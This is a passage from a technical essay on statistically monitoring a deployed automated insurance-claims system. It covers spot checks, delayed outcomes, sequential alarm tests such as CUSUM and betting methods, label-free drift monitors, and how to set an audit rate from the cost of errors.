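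Reviewing 100 random refusals and finding three wrong would give a range of 0.26% to 1.05%. That is slightly wider, but it doesn't depend on who appeals.

Statisticians can get exact estimates from incomplete outcomes under stronger conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires, roughly, that recorded information explains which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. A judge's decision may not meet the first condition, because it may depend on things nobody wrote down. An automated system can meet it more easily, because the operator can log everything the system uses. But the system may fail the second condition by refusing every claim of a certain kind, which leaves no approved claims to compare them with.

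*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions another approach, which uses differences between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would detain, so their outcomes become known. A system that applies one rule to everyone provides no such comparison, although an older, more lenient version of it might.

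### When a decision changes the outcome

Sometimes the decision changes the outcome that later arrives. Suppose a hospital's system flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases, so 30 patients deteriorate. Judged by these outcomes, only 30% of the flags were correct, when the true figure is 60%. Better treatment would make the system look even worse, and a model retrained on these outcomes would underestimate the risk such patients face without treatment.

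If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that choosing arbitrarily among the possible labels may be unethical in such cases. The later study of expert annotations evaluates these patients separately, against experts' estimates of what would have happened, and keeps the usual measures for patients whose outcomes are certain. That is sensible, but an expert who shares the treating doctors' pessimism could confirm their mistakes.

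Something similar happens when a claimant drops a claim after the insurer asks for more documents. The claimant may have been dishonest or just tired. The insurer should record the request as part of the decision and have reviewers judge the claim on the file as it stood before the request. It could also skip the request for a few randomly chosen claims and compare how many people withdraw, though it might then pay some false ones.

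### Monitors that use no labels

All of these difficulties make it tempting to monitor the system without any correct answers. There are several ways to do so, and each depends on something that a fault can break:

| Monitor | What must be true | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input-shift test | Errors rise only when the inputs change | New rules applied to the same kinds of claims |
| Confidence-based estimate | Confidence still matches how often the system is right | New errors made with high confidence |
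| Model disagreement | The correct answer for a given input is unchanged, and alternative models disagree more where the system fails | New rules, or mistakes that all the models share |

Input tests can also raise false alarms. The simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested 22 inputs at every step, and chance alone triggered occasional alerts before anything had changed. The alerts also did not track the size of the change. An alert can still be a reason to collect extra labels, since the tests take little effort to run.

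Confidence-based estimates would miss the insurer's change in policy terms. If the system's average confidence stays at 99.5%, the estimated error rate stays at 0.5% while the true rate rises to 3%.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues present a more sophisticated method, D3M, based on model disagreement, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (NeurIPS, 2025). They train the model so that its last layer yields a range of plausible alternatives as well as one answer. For each of many batches of ordinary cases, they sample 5,000 sets of alternative answers and record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model. After deployment, they calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it is unusually high.

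They tested D3M on three public datasets where the model was known to perform worse on the new data. The table shows how often it raised the alarm:

| Cases in the batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 barely got worse over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on groups that included patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model got clearly worse as the share of older patients rose, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best competing methods.

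The ability to ignore harmless changes is valuable because ordinary input tests often lack it. But the detection rates in the table are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings partly for their high detection rates, which an operator can't do for a fault it has never seen. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on ordinary data. At a 10% rate, a weekly test would raise about five false alarms a year.

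D3M's guarantees also assume that the correct answer for an input stays the same. The insurer's change in policy terms violates this assumption. The claims look the same as before, so the alternative models disagree no more than usual and D3M raises an alarm only by chance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method can fail even when the assumption holds. If the alternatives can disagree with the model as much on ordinary cases as on new ones, more data won't help. This is more likely if the original model was poorly trained.

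D3M also needs access to the model's training, which an insurer that rents a language model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

### Combining spot checks with late outcomes

Spot checks are most valuable for recent decisions, when few outcomes have arrived. After four weeks, an ordinary week's claims have produced about ten reversals. Finding ten errors would take 2,000 random checks and cost $80,000. The insurer should use most of its checks on claims decided in the past few days. It should also keep checking refusals, whose outcomes may never arrive. Approved claims from two months ago are rarely worth checking.

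Once outcomes arrive, the insurer can use them to estimate how many errors its reviewers catch. At 100 checks a week, it reviews 5,200 claims a year, of which about 26 are wrong at the ordinary error rate. If reviewers catch 23 of these and outcomes later reveal the other three, the estimated catch rate is 88%, with a range of 71% to 96%. A year of checks therefore gives only a rough estimate, and planted errors are still useful for measuring the catch rate faster.

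This test also has a selective-label problem. When a reviewer reports an error, the insurer normally corrects the claim, so no independent outcome follows. Late outcomes can therefore reveal errors that reviewers missed, but not correct decisions that they wrongly reported as errors, so an adjudicator still has to decide whether each reported error is real. Someone should also check each claim that a reviewer passed and the insurer later reversed, because the reversal may have been based on a document that arrived after the decision.

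Spot checks can also show how many errors the late outcomes miss. If an insurer estimates from random reviews that it makes about 30 wrongful refusals a week, and appeals reveal three, then appeals miss about nine in ten. The insurer could multiply the number found through future appeals by ten to estimate the total, but it would need to keep reviewing refusals because a new appeal form or a longer waiting time could change that factor.

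## Deciding when the evidence justifies an alarm

The insurer gets new spot checks every week and has to decide each time whether they justify an alarm. Suppose it runs a standard statistical test on each week's results, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the error rate stays at the tolerated 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

The insurer could make each test stricter. Cutting the weekly chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% keeps the yearly chance within 5%, but with 100 checks a week, the alarm then requires six errors in a single week. At the feared 3% error rate, that happens in only 8% of weeks, so the alarm takes 12 weeks on average, hardly faster than waiting for outcomes. Repeating the 5% test on the growing total of checks doesn't work either, because if the true rate is 1%, a false alarm is certain eventually.

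The strict weekly test is slow because it ignores earlier weeks. Four errors this week and four last week are much stronger evidence than four this week alone. Sequential methods combine evidence across weeks and account for the repeated testing.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test with no fixed sample size. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared two possibilities after every observation. For the insurer, these are a 1% error rate and a 3% one. A wrong decision is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, and a correct decision is 0.98 times as likely (0.97 / 0.99). The insurer starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 3 for every error and by 0.98 for every correct decision, and stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits:

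raise the alarm at (1 − β) / α

accept the lower rate at β / (1 − α)

α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, and β is the permitted chance of missing the fault. *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, a set of engineering course notes, gives 5% and 10% as typical values, which put the limits at 18 and 0.105. With these limits, three errors in the first 22 checks are enough to raise an alarm, and 111 correct decisions in a row are enough to end the test without one.

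The test takes roughly 200 checks on average if the true rate is 1% or 3%, and around 300 if the rate is in between. A fixed sample with the same two error probabilities needs about 390 checks. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer checks on average at either rate.

Hospitals have used the method on patient deaths. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* replayed 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts through a version that adjusted for how ill each patient was and looked for a doubling of the odds of death within 30 days. Over 83 hospital-years, it raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five at two.

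Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, so it suits the approval of a new system better than permanent monitoring. If the insurer removed the lower limit and kept multiplying, six months at the ordinary 0.5% rate would make the ratio so small that a 3% fault would take about 29 weeks just to bring it back to 1.

### The CUSUM chart

The CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by discarding old good results. The insurer uses the same multipliers but never carries forward a total below 1:

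new total = multiplier × max(old total, 1)

It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold A. With A at 1,000, the fastest alarm takes seven errors, because 3⁶ is 729 and 3⁷ is 2,187. Seven errors are still enough if up to 38 correct decisions fall among them. If more do, the alarm takes more errors.

Many users work with logarithms, adding 1.10 for an error, subtracting 0.02 for a correct decision, and never letting the sum fall below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that this floor lets the chart detect a decline quickly even after a run of good results.

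The surgical version also adjusts each score for the patient's expected risk, so the death of a low-risk patient counts for more. The insurer could do the same with its doubtful and confident claims. If doubtful claims rose from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall error rate would rise from 0.5% to about 1.3%, even if the system were no less accurate on either type of claim. An adjusted chart would not show this increase, but the insurer would still be losing more money, so it should also track the unadjusted error rate.

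Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *E-detectors* that when the error rates before and after a change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average time to a false alarm. But that average time to a false alarm applies to a single chart. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes CUSUM charts for 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at around 135 English hospital trusts, or over 16,000 charts. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the system would produce about 16 false alarms a year. An insurer with a separate chart for every product line and region has the same problem on a smaller scale.

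### Betting against the tolerated rate

The guarantees described so far assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one misread invoice format can cause errors in a whole day's claims. Betting-based tests don't require independence.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is above the tolerated rate. After each check, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

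1 + λ(L − τ)

L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, τ is the tolerated error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. With τ at 1% and λ at 2.02, an error triples the money and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.98. These are the same multipliers as Wald's, so only the guarantee changes. λ must stay below 1/τ, which is 100 here, because otherwise a single correct decision could bankrupt the gambler.

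If the chance of an error, given everything seen so far, never exceeds τ, the expected multiplier is never more than 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever the pattern of errors. The chance that $1 ever grows to $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, even if the insurer looks at the balance after every check for decades. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to monitor deployed models. Its method also works with partial losses, so L could be the share of a payment that was wrong.

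A gambler who never restarts has the same weakness as Wald's ratio, because a long good period uses up the money. Shin and colleagues therefore also restart the bet, as CUSUM does. Cao proves, again without assuming independent errors, that the average time to a false alarm in this version is at least A checks, and that the chance of a false alarm within the first m checks is at most m/A. With A at 1,000 and 100 checks a week, the average time to a false alarm is at least ten weeks, and the chance of one in the first week is at most 10%. These guarantees are much weaker than the lifetime guarantee without restarts.

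Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose winning margins vary too much from season to season for a simple statistical model. With A set to 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined.

Timans and colleagues assume that the monitor receives each label before the next decision, but review results can arrive late and out of order. Suppose the insurer's clean reviews come back in two days, but reported errors take a week because a second reviewer has to confirm them. Entering results as they arrive would put the clean ones first and delay the alarm. The insurer should enter them in the order in which it drew the claims, even if this means holding back some clean results.

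### How many checks an alarm takes

The average growth of the logarithm of the total per check is:

h = r × ln(r / τ) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r) / (1 − τ))

The error rate after the fault is r. If r is 3% and the tolerated rate is 1%, h is 0.0132. The total has to grow from 1 to 1,000, so the number of checks needed is about ln(1,000) / 0.0132, or 525. At 100 checks a week, this takes a little over five weeks and costs $21,000 in reviews. The fault causes about $650,000 in extra losses in that time.

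| Error rate after the fault | Checks to reach A = 1,000 | Weeks at 100 checks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,765 | 18 |
| 3% | 525 | 5 |
| 5% | 167 | 2 |
| 10% | 48 | half a week |

These figures assume that the insurer chose λ for the true rate. If it bets on 3% and the true rate is 2%, the alarm takes about 3,500 checks instead of 1,765. The insurer can guard against this by running several bets at once, for example on 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and raising the alarm when their average reaches 1,000. With four equal bets, the average reaches 1,000 by the time the best bet reaches 4,000, so detecting a 3% fault takes at most about 105 more checks than betting on 3% alone.

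Imperfect reviews slow the alarm further. If the insurer counts an error only when two blind reviewers both report it, it catches 81% of all errors, and the 3% fault appears as 2.5%. The alarm then takes about 890 checks, or nine weeks.

A threshold of 1,000 is also stricter than the insurer probably needs. The guarantee has to cover errors that cluster in the worst possible way, and if errors are in fact independent, false alarms are far rarer. The table compares several rules on that assumption, with perfect reviews and 100 checks a week:

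| Rule | Average time to a false alarm at 1% | Average time to catch a 3% fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three errors in one week | 13 weeks | under 2 weeks |
| Six errors in one week | about 1,900 weeks | 12 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 50 | about 70 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 1,000 | about 1,500 weeks | 5 weeks |

CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 has about as few false alarms as the six-error rule and takes less than half as long. A threshold of 50 looks like the better choice for an insurer that samples single claims at random from the whole week, since these checks come in random order and clustering matters less. At the ordinary 0.5% rate, it would raise a false alarm about once in 30 years, compared with once in 70 weeks for the three-error rule. The insurer should test the threshold on its own past data, because a bad week still affects all of that week's checks.

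A separate chart for confident claims can detect the fault even sooner. Suppose the insurer tolerates a 0.3% error rate among these claims, and the fault raises it to 2.9%. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, detection then takes about 172 checks of confident claims, or just under three weeks at 60 checks a week.

No method can remove the delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a lower bound on the delay for any detector that keeps its total chance of a false alarm over a set period below a chosen level. For long periods, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the period. In the insurer's case, covering ten years instead of one raises the bound by about 58 checks.

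### Adding machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which uses a few real labels to correct many machine-made ones, can also shorten the wait. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a monitor that uses this method.

At each step in the main experiments, the monitor receives one case with a real label and 15 without. A second model labels the 15, and the monitor uses the real labels to correct that model's average mistake. From these corrected estimates, it calculates a lower bound on the system's average error since launch. This bound has to hold at every step with a chosen probability. The monitor raises the alarm when the bound exceeds an upper bound on the error before launch by more than a set tolerance. It also uses the previous 60 steps to adjust how much weight to give the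 second model's labels.

In one test, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, while a monitor that used only real labels raised it at about step 800. A monitor with no real labels never raised it. When the classifier's own confidence replaced the second model, the new monitor still raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 790 for the monitor that used only real labels.

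A second test used a small language model that answered exam-style questions. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor took until about step 500 and the labels-only monitor until about 530. Better labeling models helped:

| Model that supplied the machine labels | Alarm with fixed weight | Alarm with adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
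| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

Even the best of these cut the labels-only delay by only about a third. With a poor labeling model, the fixed-weight version could do worse than the labels-only monitor, while the adjusted version did about as well as that monitor. Part of the reason is that adding machine labels widens the range of values each estimate can take, and the bound has to allow for this. The false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target in the question-answering test, but most experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, which an insurer might find too high.

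The bigger problem for the insurer is that Zhang and colleagues track the average error since launch, in order to detect lasting decline and ignore brief spikes. If the system has run for a year at 0.5% and then jumps to 3%, that average takes another 13 weeks to pass 1%, even if every label is free and instant. By then the outcomes have arrived anyway. The insurer would have to restart the average regularly, or use the corrected estimates in a chart that restarts itself.

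### Checking more when something looks wrong

At a fixed rate of one check per 100 claims, the insurer needs 52,500 claims to complete the 525 checks required for an alarm. If it checked every claim from the moment the fault began, it would need only 525, which its system decides in a couple of hours, but it is hard to know when to start checking every claim.

In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, posted in November 2026, Cao worked out what this ignorance costs. The paper considers rules that may check as many cases as they like once they have grounds for suspicion, but only a share b of cases while the system is healthy. If a rule chooses its checks using only the labels it has already bought, its worst-case average delay, counted in cases, is at least roughly:

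ln(A) / h + 1 / b

The first term is the number of cases needed to gather the evidence. The second is one sampling gap, the longest possible wait for the next check. For the insurer, the two terms are 525 and 100 claims, which add up to 625. The theorem applies to very large values of A, and its correction terms are large at A = 1,000, so this total is an illustration rather than a firm minimum.

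Inputs can be checked without requesting labels, so monitoring them can remove the wait. Cao's input-triggered rule divides the cases into blocks. If the inputs in one block look abnormal, the rule requests every label in the next block. The alarm still depends only on labels, so a change in inputs alone can't set it off. When a harmful change also shifts the inputs, this rule's delay is about ln(A) / h, without the extra gap.

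Cao tested the idea by predicting income and travel time from US census data. The models came from California, and the harmful changes were moves to places where the models made more errors. The label-only rules check every case while evidence of a fault is growing and pause when it runs out. In a second set of tests, the errors increased while the inputs stayed the same.

| Task and label rate | Inputs change: delay with input trigger | Inputs change: best label-only rule | Inputs unchanged: faults the input trigger missed | Inputs unchanged: delay with label-only rule |
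|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 1,063–2,030 cases | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 153 of 500 | 4,906 cases |
| Income, 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 cases | 12–13 times as long | 458 of 500 | 18,957 cases |
| Travel time, 1% | 838–1,029 cases | 4.4–4.6 times as long | 411 of 500 | 11,052 cases |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 858–1,051 cases | 18–19 times as long | 500 of 500 | 42,502 cases |

A fault counts as missed if the rule had not detected it after 200,000 cases. The comparison favored the label-only rules, since Cao picked the best of three after seeing the results. But both tasks have error rates far above the insurer's, and Cao did not test small rises above the limit.

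The insurer's missed change in policy terms leaves the inputs unchanged, so it belongs in the last two columns. Cao proposes a hybrid that splits the label budget between the two kinds of rule. The hybrid detected faults almost exactly as fast as the input trigger when inputs changed, but took roughly twice as long as the label-only rule when they didn't. On the hardest setting with unchanged inputs, it missed 49 of 500 faults, while the label-only rule missed two.

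The input trigger requested nearly every label even when the change in the data was harmless. It requested about 99.8% of labels in Washington, DC, where the income model made fewer errors than in California, and about 99.98% in Alaska. The label budget applied only to normal Californian data, and nothing limited requests after the data changed. If a hailstorm brought the insurer thousands of unusual claims that its system handled correctly, a rule like this could send nearly all of them to reviewers, at a cost of up to $400,000 a week.

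The insurer should therefore cap the extra checks, perhaps at 500 for each trigger, and continue past the cap only if those checks find too many errors. It also knows when the policy terms change and when a vendor updates the system, so it can raise the audit rate on those days without waiting for a signal.

The idea of using inputs to decide when to request labels is older. In 2022, Ginart and colleagues presented MLDemon, which combines unlabeled data with a few expert labels and decides when to request more. They proved that it performs close to the best possible for a broad class of changes. Cao points out that they measured average monitoring loss under gradual change, whereas the newer work measures how long it takes to raise an alarm.

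Raising the audit rate when the chart's total climbs can speed up detection even without an input trigger. Suppose the insurer runs its CUSUM chart at 100 checks a week, moves to 500 when the total reaches 10, and stays there until the total falls to 1. During a 3% fault, the total reaches 10 after about 130 checks on average, and the remaining 350 or so take less than a week. The total then reaches the alarm level of 1,000 after about two weeks instead of five. At the ordinary error rate, the total reaches 10 by chance only about once in 70 weeks, and each extra week of heavy checking costs $16,000.

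Changing the checking rate doesn't invalidate the betting guarantee, provided the insurer picks which claims to check without knowing which are wrong. Claims it doesn't check leave the total unchanged.

Slow reviews reduce the advantage of raising the rate on suspicion. If each review takes a week, the alarm comes after about six weeks at a fixed rate. With a rising rate it comes after about four, because the delay adds one week before the warning and another before the alarm. An insurer that plans to do this needs reviewers who can take on 400 extra claims at short notice, and it may benefit more from faster reviews than from a more sophisticated rule.

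### After the alarm

At a 3% error rate, the 525 checks that lead to an alarm contain about 16 errors. An adjudicator should reread those cases first, which costs about $640. If half of the errors are reviewers' mistakes, the insurer's review process is faulty and the system may be fine.

Meanwhile, the insurer has to limit the damage. Sending every claim to a person would cost more than the fault does. It is cheaper to hold back only the kinds of claims in which the errors occurred, along with large payments that would be hard to recover. Returning to the previous version of the system helps if an update caused the fault, but not if the policy terms are outdated, since the previous version has the same terms.

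The insurer also needs a fresh random sample to measure the fault. The checks that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate the fault, because the insurer stopped counting when the results looked worst. Another 500 checks, for $20,000, would measure a 3% error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Reviewers should record the product, rule and document involved in every error, since a shared feature may reveal the cause.

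On the CUSUM chart, the last time the total was at or below 1 is a first estimate of when the fault began. This can easily be off by a week or two, so the insurer should compare it with its record of updates and rule changes. If nothing matches, it can test old claims week by week, using the earlier plan of 221 checks per week with three errors allowed. In an eight-week period, it can test the middle first, then the middle of the half that contains the start, and so on. This finds the week the fault began in three tests, for about $26,500.

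Knowing the cause makes this search much cheaper. Suppose the fault affects only water-damage claims, which are 5% of the total, and the system gets half of them wrong. Checking ten water-damage claims from a given week costs $400 and will almost certainly show whether the fault was present that week.

The last decision is which claims to reopen. At a 3% error rate, the 52,500 claims decided over five weeks include about 1,575 wrong decisions, of which the spot checks have found about 16. The 1,575 errors cost about $790,000, but reviewing all 52,500 claims would cost $2.1 million. Reopening only the 2,625 water-damage claims would cost $105,000 and find about 1,310 of the errors. The other 260 or so are ordinary errors scattered among nearly 50,000 claims.

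On cost alone, a $40 review is worthwhile if the claim has at least an 8% chance of containing a $500 error that the insurer can still correct. The insurer may be unable to recover money it paid by mistake months ago, especially if the customer has spent it in good faith. But it can always pay a claim it wrongly refused, so it should review refusals first. It also has to contact wrongly refused claimants itself, because people who have given up won't appeal.

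Before releasing the repaired system, the insurer should rerun the claims that the system got wrong and some similar ones that it got right. If it now handles all of these correctly, the known errors are gone, but the repair may have caused new ones. Wald's test is suited to checking for new errors because it ends with a decision. Telling a 1% error rate from a 3% one takes roughly 200 random checks of the repaired system's decisions, which cost about $8,000. If the test accepts the lower rate, the insurer can reset the CUSUM total to 1 and return to 100 checks a week.

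## Setting the audit rate by what an error costs

The insurer's 100 checks a week have so far been a convenient round number. To choose the number properly, the insurer has to weigh the cost of the checks against the losses they prevent. A well-known factory rule makes this comparison with a single division, and under that rule the insurer should check nothing.

### Deming's rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming asked when a factory should inspect parts before using them. Let k be the cost of a check, L the loss from an error that gets through, and p the share of items that are wrong. Checking one item costs k and saves p × L on average, so the factory should:

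check every item if p > k / L

check no items if p < k / L

A check costs the insurer $40 and an error costs it $500, so k / L is 8%. The error rate is 0.5% in an ordinary week, 3% during the feared fault, and only 4% even among doubtful claims. Checking a claim before payment saves an average of $2.50 in an ordinary week and $15 during the fault, both less than the $40 the check costs.

Under this rule, you check either every item or none, because each check has the same cost and the same expected benefit. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* found that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan for a factory with several production stages is also to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. In 1994, the statisticians Vander Wiel and Vardeman showed that the all-or-none result holds for a much wider class of inspection plans, even if inspectors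 make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent. Mistakes change only the break-even error rate, which for the insurer rises from 8% to 8.9% if reviewers catch 90% of errors.

The rule is more useful for groups of claims than for the whole week's intake, because the threshold falls as the possible loss rises:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Error rate at which checking everything pays |
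|---|---|
| $500 | 8% |
| $5,000 | 0.8% |
| $50,000 | 0.08% |

If error rates don't vary with claim size, then before paying, the insurer should review every doubtful claim on which a mistake would cost more than $1,000 and every confident claim on which a mistake would cost more than about $36,000.

The rule also supports holding back the affected claims after an alarm. In the earlier water-damage example, reviewing all 500 such claims costs $20,000 a week and prevents up to $125,000 in losses, so the insurer should keep doing it until somebody repairs the system.

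Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but that could take a long time. Papadakis, who worked in quality control, examined several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that full inspection had saved money where Deming's rule called for it. In several of the cases, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely because the process never improved enough.

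### Why a sample can still pay for itself

Deming's rule assumes a stable error rate. Papadakis calls it a critical assumption that the factory monitors the process continuously with control charts and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. In a claims system with slow outcomes, the spot checks serve as the control chart, so the insurer can't use Deming's rule to justify dropping them.

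Vander Wiel and Vardeman's result depends on a similar condition, that the costs of different items are independent. They gave examples in which a partial check is the best policy because inspecting some items provides information about the uninspected ones.

Most of the insurer's checks are informative in this sense. If the system wrongly paid a claim because it has the old policy terms, it is probably paying other excluded claims too. Correcting the one claim saves $500, while learning about the fault a week sooner saves $125,000. A spot check that would lose $37.50 if it only corrected claims can easily be worth buying because it helps the insurer notice changes. The insurer then has to decide how many to buy.

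### The square-root rule

Engineers faced this problem with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a standby generator. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard model in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes their model, in which a machine fails at a random time and only an inspection reveals the failure. Each inspection has a fixed cost, and so does each unit of time the machine is down. The best schedule minimizes the expected total cost.

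Finding the exact schedule takes trial and error. Keller simplified the problem in 1974 in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, by treating inspections as a continuous rate of n per week instead of a list of dates. A failure then falls halfway between two inspections on average, and goes unnoticed for 1/(2n) weeks. If failures occur at a steady rate of λ per week, each undetected week costs D, and each inspection costs c, the weekly cost is:

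c × n + λ × D / (2n)

This is lowest when n = √(λD / 2c).

Planted cases fit this model well, because a single one reveals a fault that affects every claim of its kind. Suppose the insurer expects one such fault a year, costing $125,000 a week, and pays $200 to write and submit each planted case. The formula gives about 2.5 planted cases a week.

Random checks need one change. A single check proves little, so the alarm has to wait for about m checks, and at a checks a week that takes m/a weeks. The weekly cost becomes:

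k × a + λ × D × m / a

The first term is the cost of the checks. The second is the average loss from undetected faults. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = λDm/a², so the best number of checks is:

a = √(λ × D × m / k)

The audit rate comes to 178 checks a week if one fault occurs a year (λ = 1/52), a fault adds $125,000 in losses a week, each check costs $40, and a strict alarm needs 525 checks to detect a 3% error rate.

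| Checks a week | Cost of checks | Weeks to detect a fault | Average fault losses a week | Total a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 13 | $31,250 | $31,250 |
| 50 | $2,000 | 10.5 | $25,200 | $27,200 |
| 100 | $4,000 | 5.3 | $12,600 | $16,600 |
| 178 | $7,100 | 3 | $7,100 | $14,200 |
| 350 | $14,000 | 1.5 | $3,600 | $17,600 |
| 1,000 | $40,000 | 0.5 | $1,300 | $41,300 |

The totals leave out the $25,000 a week that ordinary errors cost, because the checks hardly change it. They also leave out the cost of false alarms.

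If an error costs four times as much, the best number of checks doubles, to about 355 a week. Doubling the checks halves the time it takes to detect a fault, so each fault still costs twice as much as before. The best number of checks also grows with the square root of claim volume, so an insurer with 100,000 claims a week needs about 560 checks, or 0.56% of its claims, compared with 1.8% for the original insurer. When a fixed budget covers several product lines, each line's share should be proportional to √(λDm), so a line with nine times the weekly loss of an otherwise identical line gets three times the checks.

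Improving the evidence saves more than improving the audit rate. The looser CUSUM alarm, with a threshold of 50, needs only about 250 checks to detect the fault, so the best rate falls to 123 checks a week and the total cost to $9,800. Imperfect reviews raise both figures. If the insurer counts only errors that two blind reviewers both report, the strict alarm needs about 890 checks, the best rate rises to 231 a week and the total cost rises to about $18,500. Each week of waiting for a review adds about $2,400 to the weekly cost, whatever the audit rate. At 178 checks a week, the insurer could pay up to about $13 more per check to avoid a one-week wait.

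The comparison with doing nothing may not hold, because it assumes that the insurer learns nothing until week 13. If a fifth of reversals arrive within four weeks, as in the earlier example, they could expose the fault after about five weeks at no extra cost. Waiting would then cost about $12,000 a week, which is less than the best plan with the strict alarm but still more than the plan with the looser one. However, reversals reveal only errors that somebody contests, and people rarely contest wrongful payments.

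### When nobody knows how often faults occur

The fault rate, λ, is the hardest number to supply. An insurer that has run its system for three years without a known fault can use the rule of three to set an upper limit of about one fault a year, at 95% confidence. But the record may undercount faults if nobody was checking. Keller also derived a minimax schedule for an unknown probability of failure, which minimizes the worst-case cost.

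A bad guess about the fault rate adds fairly little to the total cost. If the insurer assumes four faults a year when the true figure is one, it makes twice the ideal number of checks and its total cost rises by 25%. If it assumes one fault in four years, it makes half the ideal number and its cost rises by the same 25%. Kaio and Osaki found something similar when they compared the exact inspection schedule with three approximations in a numerical example. The first inspection came between 114 and 131 time units after the start, but the expected costs were within 0.5% of one another.

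When faults are very rare, waiting for outcomes costs less than checking. With one fault in ten years, the formula recommends 56 checks a week, and the total cost is about $4,500 a week, compared with $3,100 for waiting 13 weeks for outcomes. The two break even at about one fault every five years. A company a tenth of the insurer's size, with one fault a year, has the same figures and would also do better to wait, or to rely on cheaper evidence such as planted cases. The formula finds the best positive number of checks, so the insurer still has to compare the result with making none.

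Faults are also more likely at some times than others. In Kaio and Osaki's version of the model, the inspection rate is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. Suppose a fault is nine times as likely as usual in the week of a system update, or about 17%. The insurer should then triple its checks to about 530, enough to reach the strict alarm in one week instead of three. The extra checks cost $14,200 and save about $246,000 if the update did cause a fault, so they are worth doing whenever the chance of a fault is above about 6%.

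Some factories base the inspection rate on recent results. Brown and Rutemiller's *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D* describes how inspectors move between three levels under that standard, which the US Department of Defense published in 1963. After ten accepted deliveries in a row with few enough defects, the inspector may switch to a much smaller sample. If two of the last five deliveries fail, the inspector must keep the same sample size but allow fewer defects. The normal plan resumes after five accepted deliveries in a row. If ten deliveries in a row are inspected under the tighter plan, sampling stops until the supplier improves.

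The tightening rule makes sense for the insurer, but the relaxing rule is risky. If faults occur once a year on average, the chance of ten weeks without one is 82%, so such a run is weak evidence that faults have become rarer. Cutting the checks from 178 to 70 a week would lengthen the delay from three weeks to seven and a half. The standard's designers also didn't choose its plans to minimize cost. Brown and Rutemiller worked out what the scheme costs in inspection and in screening rejected deliveries, but their formula leaves out the cost of defects in the deliveries that pass, which are the insurer's main concern.

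### Losses that grow

The square-root rule assumes that a fault costs the same every week. Some faults get worse. Dishonest repair shops might notice that the system approves a certain kind of invoice and submit larger and larger ones. Suppose the weekly loss starts near zero and grows by G = $50,000 each week. After t weeks, the total is G × t² / 2, or $225,000 after three weeks and $900,000 after six. The insurer's weekly cost is now:

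k × a + λ × G × m² / (2a²)

and the best number of checks follows a cube root:

a = ∛(λ × G × m² / k)

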